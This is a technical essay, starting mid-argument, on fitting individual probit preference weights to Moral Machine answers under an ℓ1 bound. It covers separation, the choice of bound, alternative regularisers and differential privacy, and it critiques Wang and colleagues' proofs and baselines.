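More answers can end separation, because most people eventually contradict themselves, but they can't remove this collinearity, because the total equals the sum of the character counts in every new dilemma too. The collinearity doesn't harm predictions, and deleting the total from the feature list loses no information. Deleting a feature that separates the answers, however, would remove one of the best predictors of what the person chose, which is why Correia and colleagues stress that features without finite estimates still matter to the fit.

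The weights obtained then depend on the method of computation. The basic Newton's method fails because the curvature matrix it has to invert has no inverse. A gradient search that starts from zero always gives the total a weight equal to the sum of the 20 character weights, because each step adds multiples of difference vectors, and in every difference vector the entry for the total is the sum of the character entries. A search from another starting point would generally give different weights with the same predictions.

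### Detecting separation and what to do about it

A linear programme, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, can test for separation before the model is fitted. It finds the vector g that maximises g·v₁ + … + g·vₙ, while keeping every g·vᵢ at or above 0 and every entry of g between −1 and 1. A maximum of zero means that the answers are not separated. If the maximum is positive, the g that achieves it is a separating vector. Candès and Sur used such a programme in their simulations, as did Tang and Ye. Tang and Ye conclude that the estimate exists if only the zero vector satisfies the constraints. It is safer to check the value of the maximum, because the collinear direction in the Moral Machine coding also satisfies the constraints, so their rule would wrongly indicate separation for anyone whose answers were not separated.

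Konis (2007), in *Linear programming algorithms for detecting separated data in binary logistic regression models*, found that such a check can run fast enough to be a routine part of fitting. Free software in R runs the check and also identifies which weights would be infinite, as its guide, *Detect/check for separation and infinite maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression*, explains. Many analysts do not run such a check. Correia and colleagues warn that ignoring separation can make a program fail to converge or, worse, converge to wrong values. They cite Geyer's remark that no one knows how much applied statistics is invalid as a result.

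Their own remedy is to set aside the answers that a separating vector predicts perfectly and fit the model to the rest. In the example with ten out of ten on feature 1 and six out of ten on feature 2, this removes the ten answers about feature 1 and leaves the estimate of 0.253 for feature 2 unchanged. The remedy suits large data sets in which a few observations cause the problem. For a Moral Machine visitor with independent difference vectors, however, some g predicts every answer perfectly, so no answers would be left to fit. Finite weights for such a person require an assumption beyond the answers, such as that the person resembles other people or that the size of the weights is capped.

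## What the ℓ1 bound does to the estimate

Wang and colleagues make the second of these assumptions. They estimate a person's weights as the β that maximises the same log-likelihood L(β) as before, subject to

|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_d| ≤ B,

where d is the number of features and the researcher chooses B. With two features, the permitted weights fill a diamond whose four corners lie on the axes, at B and −B. With 23 features the shape has 46 corners, and at each corner a single feature has all the weight.

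### Why an estimate now exists

The permitted set is bounded and also closed, meaning that it includes its edge. A continuous function always reaches a maximum on such a set, and L is continuous, so at least one best set of weights exists whatever the person answered.

More than one set of weights can fit the answers best under the ℓ1 bound. As without the bound, any two best-fitting sets must give the same β·v for every answer, so the weights are unique if the difference vectors span the feature space. If they don't, the weights may not be unique. After a single answer with difference vector (1, 1), for example, any two non-negative weights that sum to B fit equally well. Wang and colleagues overlook this in a proof about a person with one difference vector of all ones and the rest close to zero. They conclude that each weight must be close to B/d, but putting all of B on one feature can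 fit almost as well.

If a person's answers are separated, the absolute values of their estimated weights sum to exactly B. Adding a small positive multiple of a separating vector g to any weights improves the fit. If the sum were less than B, we could do this without exceeding the bound, so those weights could not be the best.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on 200 Moral Machine voters with 13 answers each. Most of these voters probably had separated answers, so the researchers' choice of the bound B fixed the total size of those voters' weights. A careful voter and an erratic one can therefore get weights with the same total size.

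### The optimality conditions

When the cap binds, increasing one weight means reducing another. At the best weights, no such exchange improves the fit. Write sⱼ for the slope of L with respect to βⱼ. Weights within the cap are optimal exactly when some number μ ≥ 0 satisfies three conditions:

- every non-zero weight has sⱼ = μ if it is positive and sⱼ = −μ if it is negative;
- every zero weight has a slope between −μ and μ;
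- μ is zero if the absolute weights sum to less than B.

μ is the rate at which L would rise if the researcher relaxed the cap. A feature gets zero weight when adding a small amount of weight to it would raise L by no more than μ per unit of weight.

Call the person in the twenty-answer example Ann. She favoured feature 1 in eight pairs out of ten and feature 2 in six out of ten, and her uncapped weights were 0.842 and 0.253. They sum to 1.095, so a cap above that has no effect. With B = 0.8, the conditions require

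8λ(β₁) − 2λ(−β₁) = 6λ(β₂) − 4λ(−β₂) and β₁ + β₂ = 0.8.

The solution is β₁ = 0.68 and β₂ = 0.12, where both slopes are 0.83. As B falls further, the slope for feature 1 rises. At B = 0.535 it reaches 1.596, the slope for feature 2 when its weight is zero. Below that B, the weight on feature 2 is exactly zero.

Ben gave the same answers about feature 2 but favoured feature 1 in all ten of its pairs, so his answers are separated. The table shows both people's weights on features 1 and 2.

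| B | Ann (8 of 10, 6 of 10) | Ben (10 of 10, 6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.68, 0.12 | 0.80, 0 |
| 1 | 0.79, 0.21 | 1.00, 0 |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.25 | 1.86, 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.84, 0.25 | 4.75, 0.25 |
| No cap | 0.84, 0.25 | no finite weight, 0.25 |

At B = 1, Ann's estimated weight on feature 2 is 0.21 and Ben's is zero, although they gave identical answers about it. Reporting that Ben is indifferent to feature 2 would be wrong, because his weight is zero only since the weight fitted to his answers about feature 1 uses up the whole ℓ1 budget.

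Zeros of this kind are common when there are few answers. *Piecewise linear regularized solution paths* (2007) notes that when there are more features than observations, an ℓ1-regularised problem always has a solution with no more non-zero weights than observations. So for a visitor who answers 13 dilemmas, at least one of the best fits under the ℓ1 bound sets ten or more of the 23 weights to zero, whatever the visitor cares about.

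The cap can also distort trade-offs even when it barely changes ordinary predictions. Ann's uncapped weights imply that one unit of feature 1 is worth 3.3 units of feature 2. At B = 0.8 it is worth 5.6, and below B = 0.535 no amount of feature 2 can make up for any loss of feature 1. Yet the predicted probability that she chooses one unit of feature 1 over one unit of feature 2 only falls from 0.72 without a cap to 0.71 at B = 0.8 and 0.69 at B = 0.5.

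### Units, overlapping features and confident predictions

Without the bound, the units of a feature don't matter. If a researcher recorded feature 2 in half-units, every difference of 1 would become 2, Ann's weight would halve to 0.127, and all the predictions would stay the same. With B = 0.8, the halved weight also counts half as much toward the bound. Ann's new weights are 0.70 and 0.10, and 0.10 per half-unit is 0.20 per original unit, up from 0.12. The change in coding alone means that one unit of feature 1 is now worth 3.6 original units of feature 2 instead of 5.6.

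The Moral Machine features have no natural common unit. In the coding used for the brake-failure dilemma, legality can differ by 2 between the outcomes, the passenger feature by only 1, and a character count by several, so the same weight on each would have very different effects. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation across all dilemmas, but a given weight then has a larger effect when placed on a feature that rarely varies. Any choice of units involves an assumption about which features deserve large effects.

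Overlapping features cause a related problem. Suppose someone counts every death as −0.5, whoever the victim is. The model can represent this with a weight of −0.5 on the total count, which has an ℓ1 norm of 0.5, or with −0.5 on each of the 20 character types, which has an ℓ1 norm of 10. Without the bound, the two codings fit equally well, but B = 2 allows only the first. Removing the total from the feature list would make no difference without the bound, but with B = 2 it would limit the weight to −0.1 per death.

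More generally, for any set of character weights with zero on the total, the equivalent coding with the smallest ℓ1 norm puts the median of 21 numbers (the 20 character weights and zero) on the total and subtracts it from every character weight. This median is unique, so a binding cap picks out a single point on the line of equivalent weights that the total count creates. In this coding, a zero on "elderly man" means that his death counts as much as the weight on the total. If the total has a weight of −0.5, a cat whose death counts for −0.1 needs a weight of +0.4. The cap therefore doesn't make it any safer to interpret the character weights one at a time.

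The ℓ1 bound also limits how extreme the predicted probabilities can be. The absolute weights sum to at most B, so the utility gap β·v can't exceed B times the largest absolute entry in v. If no feature differs by more than 1, every predicted probability lies between Φ(−B) and Φ(B). That range is 0.159 to 0.841 at B = 1 and 0.023 to 0.977 at B = 2. With B = 1, even if a visitor has always saved a person over a cat, the model predicts at least about a 16% chance that they will save the cat when the choice is between one person and one cat. Larger differences widen the range, so if the largest difference is five, the upper limit is Φ(5B). The choice of B is therefore partly an assumption about how often people contradict their own values.

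### Computing the capped weights

Newton's method from the previous sections doesn't enforce the cap, but a slightly modified gradient search does. Projected gradient ascent takes an ordinary uphill step and, if the result exceeds the cap, moves to the nearest permitted point. To find that point, it shrinks every weight toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, with the amount chosen so that the absolute weights sum to B.

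For Ann with B = 0.8, we start from zero with a step size of 0.157, the reciprocal of the curvature there. The first step gives weights of 0.752 and 0.251. Their sum, 1.003, exceeds B, so we subtract 0.101 from each to get 0.65 and 0.15. A second round gives 0.68 and 0.12, which are correct to two decimal places. With B = 0.5, subtracting 0.251 from each weight after the first step would leave the second slightly below zero, so we set it to zero and the first weight becomes 0.5.

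The Frank-Wolfe method requires no projection. At each step the program finds the feature with the steepest slope and moves part or all of the way towards the corner that puts the whole budget on that feature. Ann's slope is steepest for feature 1, so the program first moves to (0.8, 0). There the slopes are 0.21 and 1.60, so the next corner is (0, 0.8), and a search along the line between the two corners finds (0.68, 0.12). With many features the path zigzags and can take many steps. Since L is concave, its value is within B·max|sⱼ| − β·∇L of the best achievable value, so the program can stop when this number is small enough.

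The ℓ1 bound is closely related to boosting, a machine-learning method that builds a predictor by repeatedly adding weight to simple components. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) showed in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* that boosting approximately minimises its loss under an ℓ1 constraint, and that more iterations correspond to a looser constraint.

Wang and colleagues do not name their solver, but the choice matters less with a cap, because a separated person's weights no longer grow until the program stops. Two correct solvers will agree on the fitted gaps but may report different weights when the maximum is not unique.

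### Choosing B

To choose B for accurate predictions, a researcher can hide some of the answers, fit the weights to the rest for several values of B, and see which value gives the hidden answers the highest probability. Hiding each of Ann's twenty answers in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the hidden answers gives −13.9 with all weights at zero, −12.7 at B = 0.3, −12.5 at B = 0.4, −12.9 at B = 0.8 and −14.3 without a cap. The uncapped weights predict worse than a coin toss, mainly because they give the rare contrary answers too low a probability when those are hidden.

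The best of these caps gives feature 2 a weight of zero when the model is fitted to all twenty answers. That is sensible for predicting Ann's next answer from so little evidence, but it describes her values poorly. Twenty answers are also too few to choose B reliably, because B = 0.4 makes the twenty hidden answers only about 1.5 times as probable as B = 0.8 does. Thirteen answers would be even less reliable. It is more practical to pick one B for everybody by adding up the scores of many people.

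The score should be the log-probability of the hidden answers, not the percentage predicted correctly. The percentage depends only on which option has the higher utility, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not change it.

Wang and colleagues instead used B = 2 in their main experiments and found that accuracy was relatively high when B was around 2 or 3. They measured accuracy as the share of test cases in which the noisy weights favour the same option as the true ones, and the noise they add for privacy grows with B. Their result is therefore weak evidence of which cap best predicts people's answers without added noise. In their simulation with ten features, the absolute values of a voter's true weights sum to about 9.2 on average, so a cap of 2 shrinks the typical voter's weights to less than a quarter of their real size, which the accuracy measure doesn't capture.

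Other methods also require choosing a limit. Hastie, Rosset and colleagues (2004), in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, argue that the equivalent choice for that classifier can be critical, and that analysts often accept a default that barely restricts the model. They found a way to compute the solutions for all values of the parameter with about as much computation as one solution takes. Such shortcuts are possible partly because the solutions move in straight lines as the limit changes. With an ℓ1 penalty, this happens for losses that are nearly quadratic, which −ln Φ is not. For the probit model, one can fit the model at a grid of limits in increasing order and start each search from the previous solution.

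### What happens when B is very large

For a separated person, the weights grow without limit as B rises, but their proportions usually converge. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, identifies the limit for a broad class of models. The margin of a weight vector is the smallest utility gap it gives in favour of any chosen option, after the vector is rescaled so that its absolute weights sum to 1. The paper's theorem applies when some weights strictly favour every option the person chose. If the loss, which penalises wrong or uncertain predictions, vanishes fast enough as the utility gap grows, the rescaled weights approach those with the largest margin.

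The required condition on a loss C is that, for every ε > 0, the ratio C(t(1 − ε))/C(t) tends to infinity as t grows. Rosset and colleagues check it for the logistic loss but do not mention probit. The probit loss is −ln Φ(t), which for large t is approximately φ(t)/t. For ε between 0 and 1, the ratio is then approximately

exp(t²(2ε − ε²)/2)/(1 − ε),

which tends to infinity. When ε is 1 or more, the numerator is at least ln 2 while the denominator goes to zero, so the ratio again tends to infinity. The theorem therefore covers the probit loss. It is stated for a penalty that shrinks to zero, but the central step of the proof compares weight vectors of equal ℓ1 size, so the argument carries over to a cap that grows.

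Rosset and colleagues list 1/t as a loss that does not qualify, and *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models* (2019) gives an example with that loss in which the norm-constrained solutions do not approach the largest margin.

The two dilemmas from the previous section have difference vectors (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The margin is largest at (0.4, 0.6), where both gaps are 0.2. With B = 1 the capped weights are 0.49 and 0.51. With B = 10 they are 4.04 and 5.96, close to the 4 and 6 that the theorem predicts.

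The theorem doesn't cover Ben's case, because no weights give every option he chose a strictly higher utility than the one he rejected. As the ℓ1 bound grows, his weight on feature 2 approaches the value it would have without the bound, and the weight on feature 1 takes up the rest, so feature 2's share of the total weight shrinks towards zero.

In the cases the theorem does cover, the closest calls determine the weights, and an answer with a large gap has almost no influence. This is a risk for moral judgements, because the person may have been least sure about the closest calls. Rosset and colleagues leave open whether weights with the largest margin predict well. They report that statistical intuition and some experiments support a tighter limit, but that such weights have done reasonably well in many other cases.

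### Other ways to keep the weights finite

The lasso, a standard method in regression, subtracts a penalty from L instead of imposing a cap. It maximises L(β) − κ(|β₁| + … + |β_d|), where the researcher chooses κ. For any one person, some κ gives the same weights as a given cap. For Ann, κ = 0.83 matches a cap of 0.8. But the matching κ differs between people, so applying one κ to everyone is not the same as applying one cap. With κ = 0.83, Ben's weights are 1.80 and 0.12, so his weight on feature 2 equals Ann's. His answers about feature 1 no longer reduce his weight on feature 2, because the penalty does not fix a limit on the combined size of the two weights.

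Under a penalty, the researcher gives up direct control of the sum of the absolute weights. The log-likelihood L is −0.693n for n answers when all the weights are zero, and it can never exceed 0, so the sum is at most 0.693n/κ, where κ is the strength of the penalty. That limit rises with n, which makes a cap on the sum more convenient for the privacy calculations.

An ℓ2 bound limits the square root of the sum of squared weights (the ℓ2 norm). The permitted region is round, with no corners, so the bound has no built-in tendency to set weights to exactly zero. After a single answer with difference vector (2, 1), an ℓ1 bound puts all the weight on feature 1, while an ℓ2 bound divides it two to one. Rescaling a feature still changes the result under an ℓ2 bound, and the total count keeps most of its advantage. The smallest weights, by ℓ2 norm, that count every death as −0.5 are about −0.476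 on the total and −0.024 on each character type.

When the answers are strictly separated, gradient descent without a cap on the weights behaves much like an ℓ2 bound. For convex, smoothly decreasing losses, *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that gradient descent converges to a direction if and only if the norm-bounded solutions converge to the same direction as the bound grows. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives conditions under which this is the direction of largest margin, and the probit loss satisfies the main condition. An analyst who fits separated answers without a cap therefore still limits the weights by stopping the program, but doesn't choose the limit.

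A Gaussian prior treats the weights as draws from a normal distribution, typically with mean zero. The most probable weights are then those that maximize the log-likelihood minus a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. The analyst has to choose the prior variance, as with B, but the full posterior distribution also shows how uncertain each weight is. A wide posterior on feature 2 would show that Ben's view of it is poorly known, which an estimate of zero can't show. The ℓ1-bounded estimate is also the most probable point of a posterior, given a prior that is uniform over the permitted set. The mean of that posterior would rarely have a weight of exactly zero, so the zeros come partly from reporting the peak.

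Jeffreys' prior gives a penalty whose size does not have to be chosen. It adds to the log-likelihood half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how much information the answers give about the weights. Very large weights make every choice almost certain, so further answers would give little information and the added term falls without limit. This keeps the weights finite even when the answers are separated. But when the difference vectors do not span the feature space, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so the penalty can't be used on one Moral Machine session with 23 features.

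The next table applies each method to Ann and Ben. Some settings are stricter than others, so the useful comparison is between Ann and Ben within each row.

| Method | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 bound, B = 1 | 0.79, 0.21 | 1.00, 0 |
| ℓ1 penalty, κ = 0.83 | 0.68, 0.12 | 1.80, 0.12 |
| ℓ2 bound of 1 | 0.84, 0.25 | 0.99, 0.17 |
| Gaussian prior, variance 1 | 0.70, 0.22 | 1.47, 0.22 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.78, 0.24 | 1.84, 0.24 |

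Only the two bounds give Ann and Ben different weights on feature 2. A Gaussian prior seems better for describing one person's values from a short session, because it works with any number of answers and a large weight on one feature doesn't leave less for unrelated features. The ℓ1 bound is more attractive when the researcher needs a guaranteed limit on the total size of the weights, or has good reason to think only a few features matter.

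### When few features matter

*Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) gives the strongest theoretical case for an ℓ1 bound. It shows that if only s of d weights are non-zero, a number of yes-or-no answers proportional to s·log(2d/s) is enough to estimate the direction of the weight vector to a given accuracy. The result holds even if the link function is unknown and chance reverses nearly half the answers, though more answers are needed as reversals become more common.

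Their estimator differs from capped maximum likelihood. In the notation used here, it adds up all the difference vectors and finds the weights with the largest dot product with that sum, while keeping the sum of the absolute weights at most √s and their Euclidean length at most 1. It recovers only the direction of the weights, so it can estimate trade-offs but not how consistently a person chooses.

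The saving from sparsity is also small in a problem of this size. With 22 features, s·log(2d/s) is 8.1 if three of them matter and 15.2 if all of them do, so estimating the weights takes a little over half as many answers when a person cares about only three features. With 200 features, the two values are 14.7 and 138.6. The theorem leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified, so these values are not the number of questions to ask.

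A more serious obstacle is that the proof requires the difference vectors to follow a normal distribution. Plan and Vershynin exclude discrete features, which can make different weights impossible to tell apart with any amount of data. For example, if two features can differ only by −1, 0 or 1 and a person chooses without error, weights of (1, 0.3) and (1, 0.6) produce the same answer to every question. Moral Machine features are discrete in the same way. An extension in the same paper allows correlated features, but the number of answers it requires grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. Including the total count makes the smallest eigenvalue zero, so the guarantee no longer applies.

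Plan and Vershynin also survey results that are closer to the capped probit model. These results concern maximum likelihood with an ℓ1 penalty and allow discrete features, but they require a limit on the size of the true weights. As in Thurstone's method, the person's choices must be somewhat inconsistent to show how far apart two utilities are.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study non-negative weights that sum to exactly 1, under a general noise model that includes probit. They prove that, for many distributions of question pairs, no method can efficiently recover the weights from randomly drawn pairs, even if the answers contain no errors. These weights already satisfy an ℓ1 constraint, so the constraint can't make up for uninformative questions. When the researcher can choose each pair based on earlier answers,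 the weights can be recovered efficiently, with or without noise.

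## The bound as a limit on what one person's answers reveal

A person's moral weights can show that they value executives above homeless people, or men above women, and others could use that against that person. Even publishing only the average over many people can reveal an individual's weights.

Suppose a panel of 50 people publishes its average weights, and an executive's death counts for 0.020 more than a homeless person's. After one more person joins, the average gap is 0.036. Anyone can multiply each average gap by the number of people and subtract: 51 × 0.036 − 50 × 0.020 = 0.836. Apart from rounding, that is the newcomer's own gap. The same subtraction recovers all 23 of the newcomer's weights, which are a good guide to how the newcomer answered. It also works for a larger panel if the averages are published to more decimal places.

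Wang and colleagues argue from a different example, an attack that used a trained face-recognition model to recover an image close to one person's face. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises the same concern about public rankings of language models, which can reveal individual preferences even if nobody releases the underlying comparisons.

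### Differential privacy

The standard defence is to add random noise before publishing, and differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives. Call two data sets D and D′ neighbours if they differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure Y is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

P[Y(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[Y(D′) is in S].

The output can therefore change the odds between any two guesses about a person's answers by at most a factor of e^ε. Someone who starts out thinking two guesses equally likely can become at most 52.5 per cent sure of one of them if ε = 0.1, 73 per cent if ε = 1, and 99.995 per cent if ε = 10. The limit holds even if the attacker knows everyone else's answers.

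According to Wang and colleagues, most experimental studies use an ε between 0.1 and 10. They report that Google Chrome allowed an ε of at most 2 per piece of data and 9 per user. Apple claimed between 1 and 2 per piece of data per day, though an outside study found values as high as 16.

The guarantee covers one publication. If a panel publishes a new average every month with ε = 1 each time, a member's total ε after a year is 12. Differential privacy also doesn't hide what the panel as a whole thinks. If the average shows that nearly everyone favours the young, an outsider can guess that a particular member does too, and could have made the same guess if that member had not taken part.

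### Why the ℓ1 norm suits Laplace noise

The Laplace distribution with scale b has density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b), a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall exponentially on both sides. Suppose a researcher wants to publish d numbers, f₁(D) to f_d(D), and adds independent Laplace noise to each. For any published list o, the density under D divided by the density under D′ is the product over all d numbers of

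exp((|oⱼ − fⱼ(D′)| − |oⱼ − fⱼ(D)|)/b).

By the triangle inequality, the difference between the two absolute values is at most |fⱼ(D) − fⱼ(D′)|. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the whole ratio is at most

exp((|f₁(D) − f₁(D′)| + … + |f_d(D) − f_d(D′)|)/b).

The sum in the exponent is the ℓ1 distance between the two results. Its largest value over all neighbours is the sensitivity, Δ. Setting b = Δ/ε keeps the ratio at or below e^ε, as ε-differential privacy requires.

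This theorem is well established, and *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) states it in a form that a proof assistant can check. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) points out that Laplace noise with a scale smaller than Δ/ε does not give ε-differential privacy, and shows that software often uses too small a scale because it underestimates Δ.

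Laplace noise would work less well with an ℓ2 bound. Weights with an ℓ2 norm of B can have an ℓ1 norm as large as B√d, where d is the number of features. For 23 features, this is 4.8B, so the noise would need to be 4.8 times as large. Normally distributed noise fits an ℓ2 bound better, but its privacy guarantee includes a small allowance for failure.

### How far one person can move the average

If a person's answers change, their weights go from some β to some β′. Both have an ℓ1 norm of at most B, so the triangle inequality limits the ℓ1 distance between them:

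‖β − β′‖₁ ≤ ‖β‖₁ + ‖β′‖₁ ≤ 2B.

Each person's weights count for 1/N of an average over N people, and their ℓ1 norm is at most B, so changing one person's answers moves the average by at most 2B/N in ℓ1 distance. This maximum change is the average's sensitivity, and the noise added to each weight therefore needs a scale of 2B/(Nε). Without the bound, one person could move the average by any amount, and no finite amount of noise would be guaranteed to hide that person's weights.

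The formula requires each person to count only once. If someone plays on a phone and a laptop and the collector treats them as two people, their answers can move the average by up to 4B/N. Noise calibrated to 2B/N then gives that person a privacy guarantee of 2ε instead of ε.

### Four settings

Wang and colleagues distinguish four settings according to what the noise protects and who adds it. The noise can protect all of a person's answers or only one. If people trust the collector, they send their exact weights, and the collector adds noise once, to the average. Otherwise, each person adds noise to their own weights before sending them, and can also choose their own ε.

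| What the noise protects | Who adds it | Noise scale on each weight |
|---|---|---|
| All of a person's answers | Trusted collector, to the average | 2B/(Nε) |
| One answer | Trusted collector, to the average | 2B/(Nε) |
| All of a person's answers | Each person, to their own weights | 2B/ε |
| One answer | Each person, to their own weights | 2B/ε |

Adding noise to the average protects people only from those who see the published result. The collector still holds everyone's exact weights, and a thief or a court could obtain them. But against an attacker who already knows everyone else's weights, it protects a person as well as having each person add noise to their own weights. The attacker can multiply the published average by N and subtract the others' weights, but this leaves the target's weights with noise of scale N × 2B/(Nε) = 2B/ε.

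### One answer can matter as much as all of them

The table has the same noise scale for protecting one answer as for protecting all 13. Wang and colleagues prove that a single answer needs this much noise by considering a person whose answers are all nearly uninformative except one. Reversing that answer moves the estimate by almost 2B. The proof wrongly assumes that the cap divides B equally among the features, as explained in the previous section, but its conclusion is correct.

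A simpler example is a visitor who judges only one dilemma. The capped estimate puts the whole budget B on features that favour the chosen option. If the visitor had chosen the other option, every weight would have the opposite sign or be zero, so the two estimates are exactly 2B apart.

Weights estimated from longer records can also be unstable. In the two-dilemma example with difference vectors (2, −1) and (−1, 1), the weights at B = 1 are 0.49 and 0.51. Reversing the second answer changes them to 1 and 0, a distance of 1.02 out of a possible 2. Ann's weights, from the twenty-answer example, are much more stable. If she had favoured feature 1 seven times instead of eight, her weights at B = 1 would move from 0.79 and 0.21 to 0.52 and 0.25, a distance of about 0.31. The noise has to be large enough for the worst case, even for people like Ann, because noise fitted to each person's actual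 answers could itself reveal something about those answers.

This instability is a problem even for someone who doesn't care about privacy, because one careless click in a short session can change which feature appears to matter most to the person answering.

Other summaries of the answers change less when one answer is reversed. For example, reversing one of 13 answers changes the person's average difference vector by only 2/13 of that answer's difference vector, so protecting a single answer takes a thirteenth of the noise needed to protect all 13. The estimator of Plan and Vershynin, described in the previous section, depends on the answers only through the sum of the difference vectors, so a researcher could add the noise to that sum and then estimate the weights.

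### How large the noise is

The chance that Laplace noise with scale b exceeds t in absolute value is e^(−t/b). With d weights, the chance that any of them exceeds t is therefore at most d·e^(−t/b), a bound that *Private Learning and Sanitization* (2014) gives alongside the theorem on Laplace noise. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

t = b × ln(d/0.05).

For 23 features the logarithm is ln 460, or 6.13. With B = 1 and ε = 1, if a trusted collector adds noise to the average weights of the 1,303,778 people in the Moral Machine data, b is 2/1,303,778. The noise on every weight is below 0.0000094 with 95 per cent confidence. Sampling error would be much larger. If a weight varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of its average is about 0.0002.

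If each person adds their own noise, b is 2 and the limit is 12.3. No weight can exceed 1 in absolute value when B = 1, so one person's noisy weights are practically useless on their own. Laplace noise has variance 2b² (*Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy*, 2021), so each person's noise has a standard deviation of 2.83. Averaging across people makes the weights usable because it reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √N.

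With 95 per cent confidence, the noise on all 23 weights stays below the level shown in the table, for B = 1 and ε = 1. The last column uses a normal approximation for the averages.

| Number of people | Noise added once, by a trusted collector | Noise added by each person, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 200 | 0.061 | 0.61 |
| 1,303,778 | 0.0000094 | 0.0076 |

The absolute values of the 23 average weights sum to at most 1, so their mean is at most 0.043. With 200 people, noise of up to 0.61 would obscure the average weights. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise on each weight to 0.01 requires about 280 people with a trusted collector and 80,000 without one.

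### Adding noise to the likelihood instead

Adding noise to each person's weights damages them so much that Wang and colleagues also propose a third algorithm, which protects single answers without a trusted collector. It adapts a method from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Mechanism*, which adds noise to the function being maximised instead of to its solution. This avoids having to calculate the solution's sensitivity, which is often hard, and uses the sensitivity of a polynomial's coefficients, which is easy to calculate.

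The probit log-likelihood is not a polynomial, so the algorithm replaces each term with its quadratic approximation around zero:

ln Φ(t) ≈ ln ½ + 0.798t − 0.318t².

The approximate log-likelihood then depends on the answers only through the coefficients of the weights, their squares and their pairwise products. With 23 features, there are 23 linear and 276 quadratic coefficients. Each person adds Laplace noise to every coefficient and finds the weights that maximise the resulting function.

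Without noise, this approximation reaches its maximum at the point that Newton's method reaches in one step from zero, which is (0.752, 0.251) for Ann. Ben has no finite probit weight on feature 1 without a cap, but the approximation gives him a weight of 1.25 because the parabola turns downwards when the utility gap exceeds 1.25. The approximation therefore has a finite maximum even under separation, provided that the difference vectors span the feature space.

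The noise removes this advantage. Wang and colleagues rescale the features so that no difference vector is longer than 1, and show that changing one answer then changes the coefficients by at most

2(√(2d/π) + d/π)

in the ℓ1 norm. For 23 features this is 22.3, which is also the noise scale when ε = 1. Thirteen answers contribute at most 13/π, or 4.1, to the 23 coefficients of the squared weights combined, an average of 0.18 each. The noise on each of these coefficients is typically more than a hundred times larger, and about half the time it makes the coefficient positive.

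If even one squared weight has a positive coefficient, the objective has no maximum, because it rises without limit as that weight grows. For a Moral Machine voter, the chance that all 23 of these coefficients stay negative is less than one in six million at ε = 1 and less than one in a million at ε = 10. In the simulations with 10 features and 50 answers, the chance that all the coefficients stay negative is at most about one in 300 at ε = 1 and 27 per cent at ε = 10. The chance that a maximum exists is even lower, because noise on the products of weights can also remove it.

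Zhang and colleagues had identified this problem and offered three remedies:

- Drawing new noise until a maximum exists, which doubles the privacy cost from ε to 2ε.
- Adding a penalty on the squared weights, which makes a maximum more likely but doesn't guarantee one. They found that four times the standard deviation of the noise worked well.
- Removing the directions in which the noisy objective does not curve downwards.

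None of these remedies suits a single Moral Machine session. Redrawing would take millions of attempts per person. The recommended penalty would be about 126 at ε = 1 and would far outweigh the 4.1 that the answers contribute. Removing directions would mostly select for favourable noise. Wang and colleagues mention none of these remedies, and their third algorithm omits the cap B, which would have kept the weights finite.

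The original method suits a different task, fitting a single regression to many people's records. Zhang and colleagues tested it on census data, with 370,000 records from the United States and 190,000 from Brazil. The noise scale depends on the number of features, not the number of records, so the noise hardly matters with that many records. It would also hardly matter in a single fit to all 18 million Moral Machine answers, but that fit would produce one set of weights for everybody instead of an average of individual weights.

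### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated voters and on their sample of up to 200 Moral Machine voters, with B = 2 and ε from 0.01 to 10. For the simulations, they used 50 or 100 voters, usually with 10 features and 50 comparisons each, and drew weights and dilemmas the same way Noothigattu and colleagues had. Accuracy is again how often the noisy and true weights favour the same option. A real voter's true weights are unknown, so the Moral Machine comparison was presumably with weights estimated without noise.

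Accuracy rose with ε, the number of voters and the number of answers per voter, and fell as the number of features grew. Adding noise to the average weights was the most accurate method, followed by adding noise to the likelihood. Adding noise to each person's weights was much less accurate because the noise remains large relative to the average weights. With 200 voters, B = 2 and ε = 1, this noise still has a standard deviation of 0.4 after averaging, while the mean absolute value of the 23 average weights is at most 0.087. If a trusted collector adds noise to the average instead, the standard deviation is 0.028.

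Simulated voters could also choose their own ε for the noise added to the likelihood. By default, 54 per cent were "conservative", with values between 0.01 and 0.2; 36 per cent were "moderate", with values between 0.2 and 1; and the other 10 per cent used 1. Accuracy fell as the share of conservative voters grew.

The paper's main result is that noise on the average and noise on the likelihood keep accuracy above 80 per cent when ε is above 0.3 and above 90 per cent when ε is above 1. These percentages are relative to a baseline without privacy, and the baseline is doubtful. The paper gives it as 92.4 per cent for 50 simulated voters with 100 comparisons each and 98.2 per cent for 200 Moral Machine voters, but Noothigattu and colleagues report the same two figures for different experiments. Their 92.4 per cent came from 20 simulated voters choosing among five options, and their 98.2 per cent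 measured how well averaged weights reproduce a vote among all 1.3 million people. The later paper seems to have taken its baselines from the earlier one, in which case its relative accuracies compare results from different tests.

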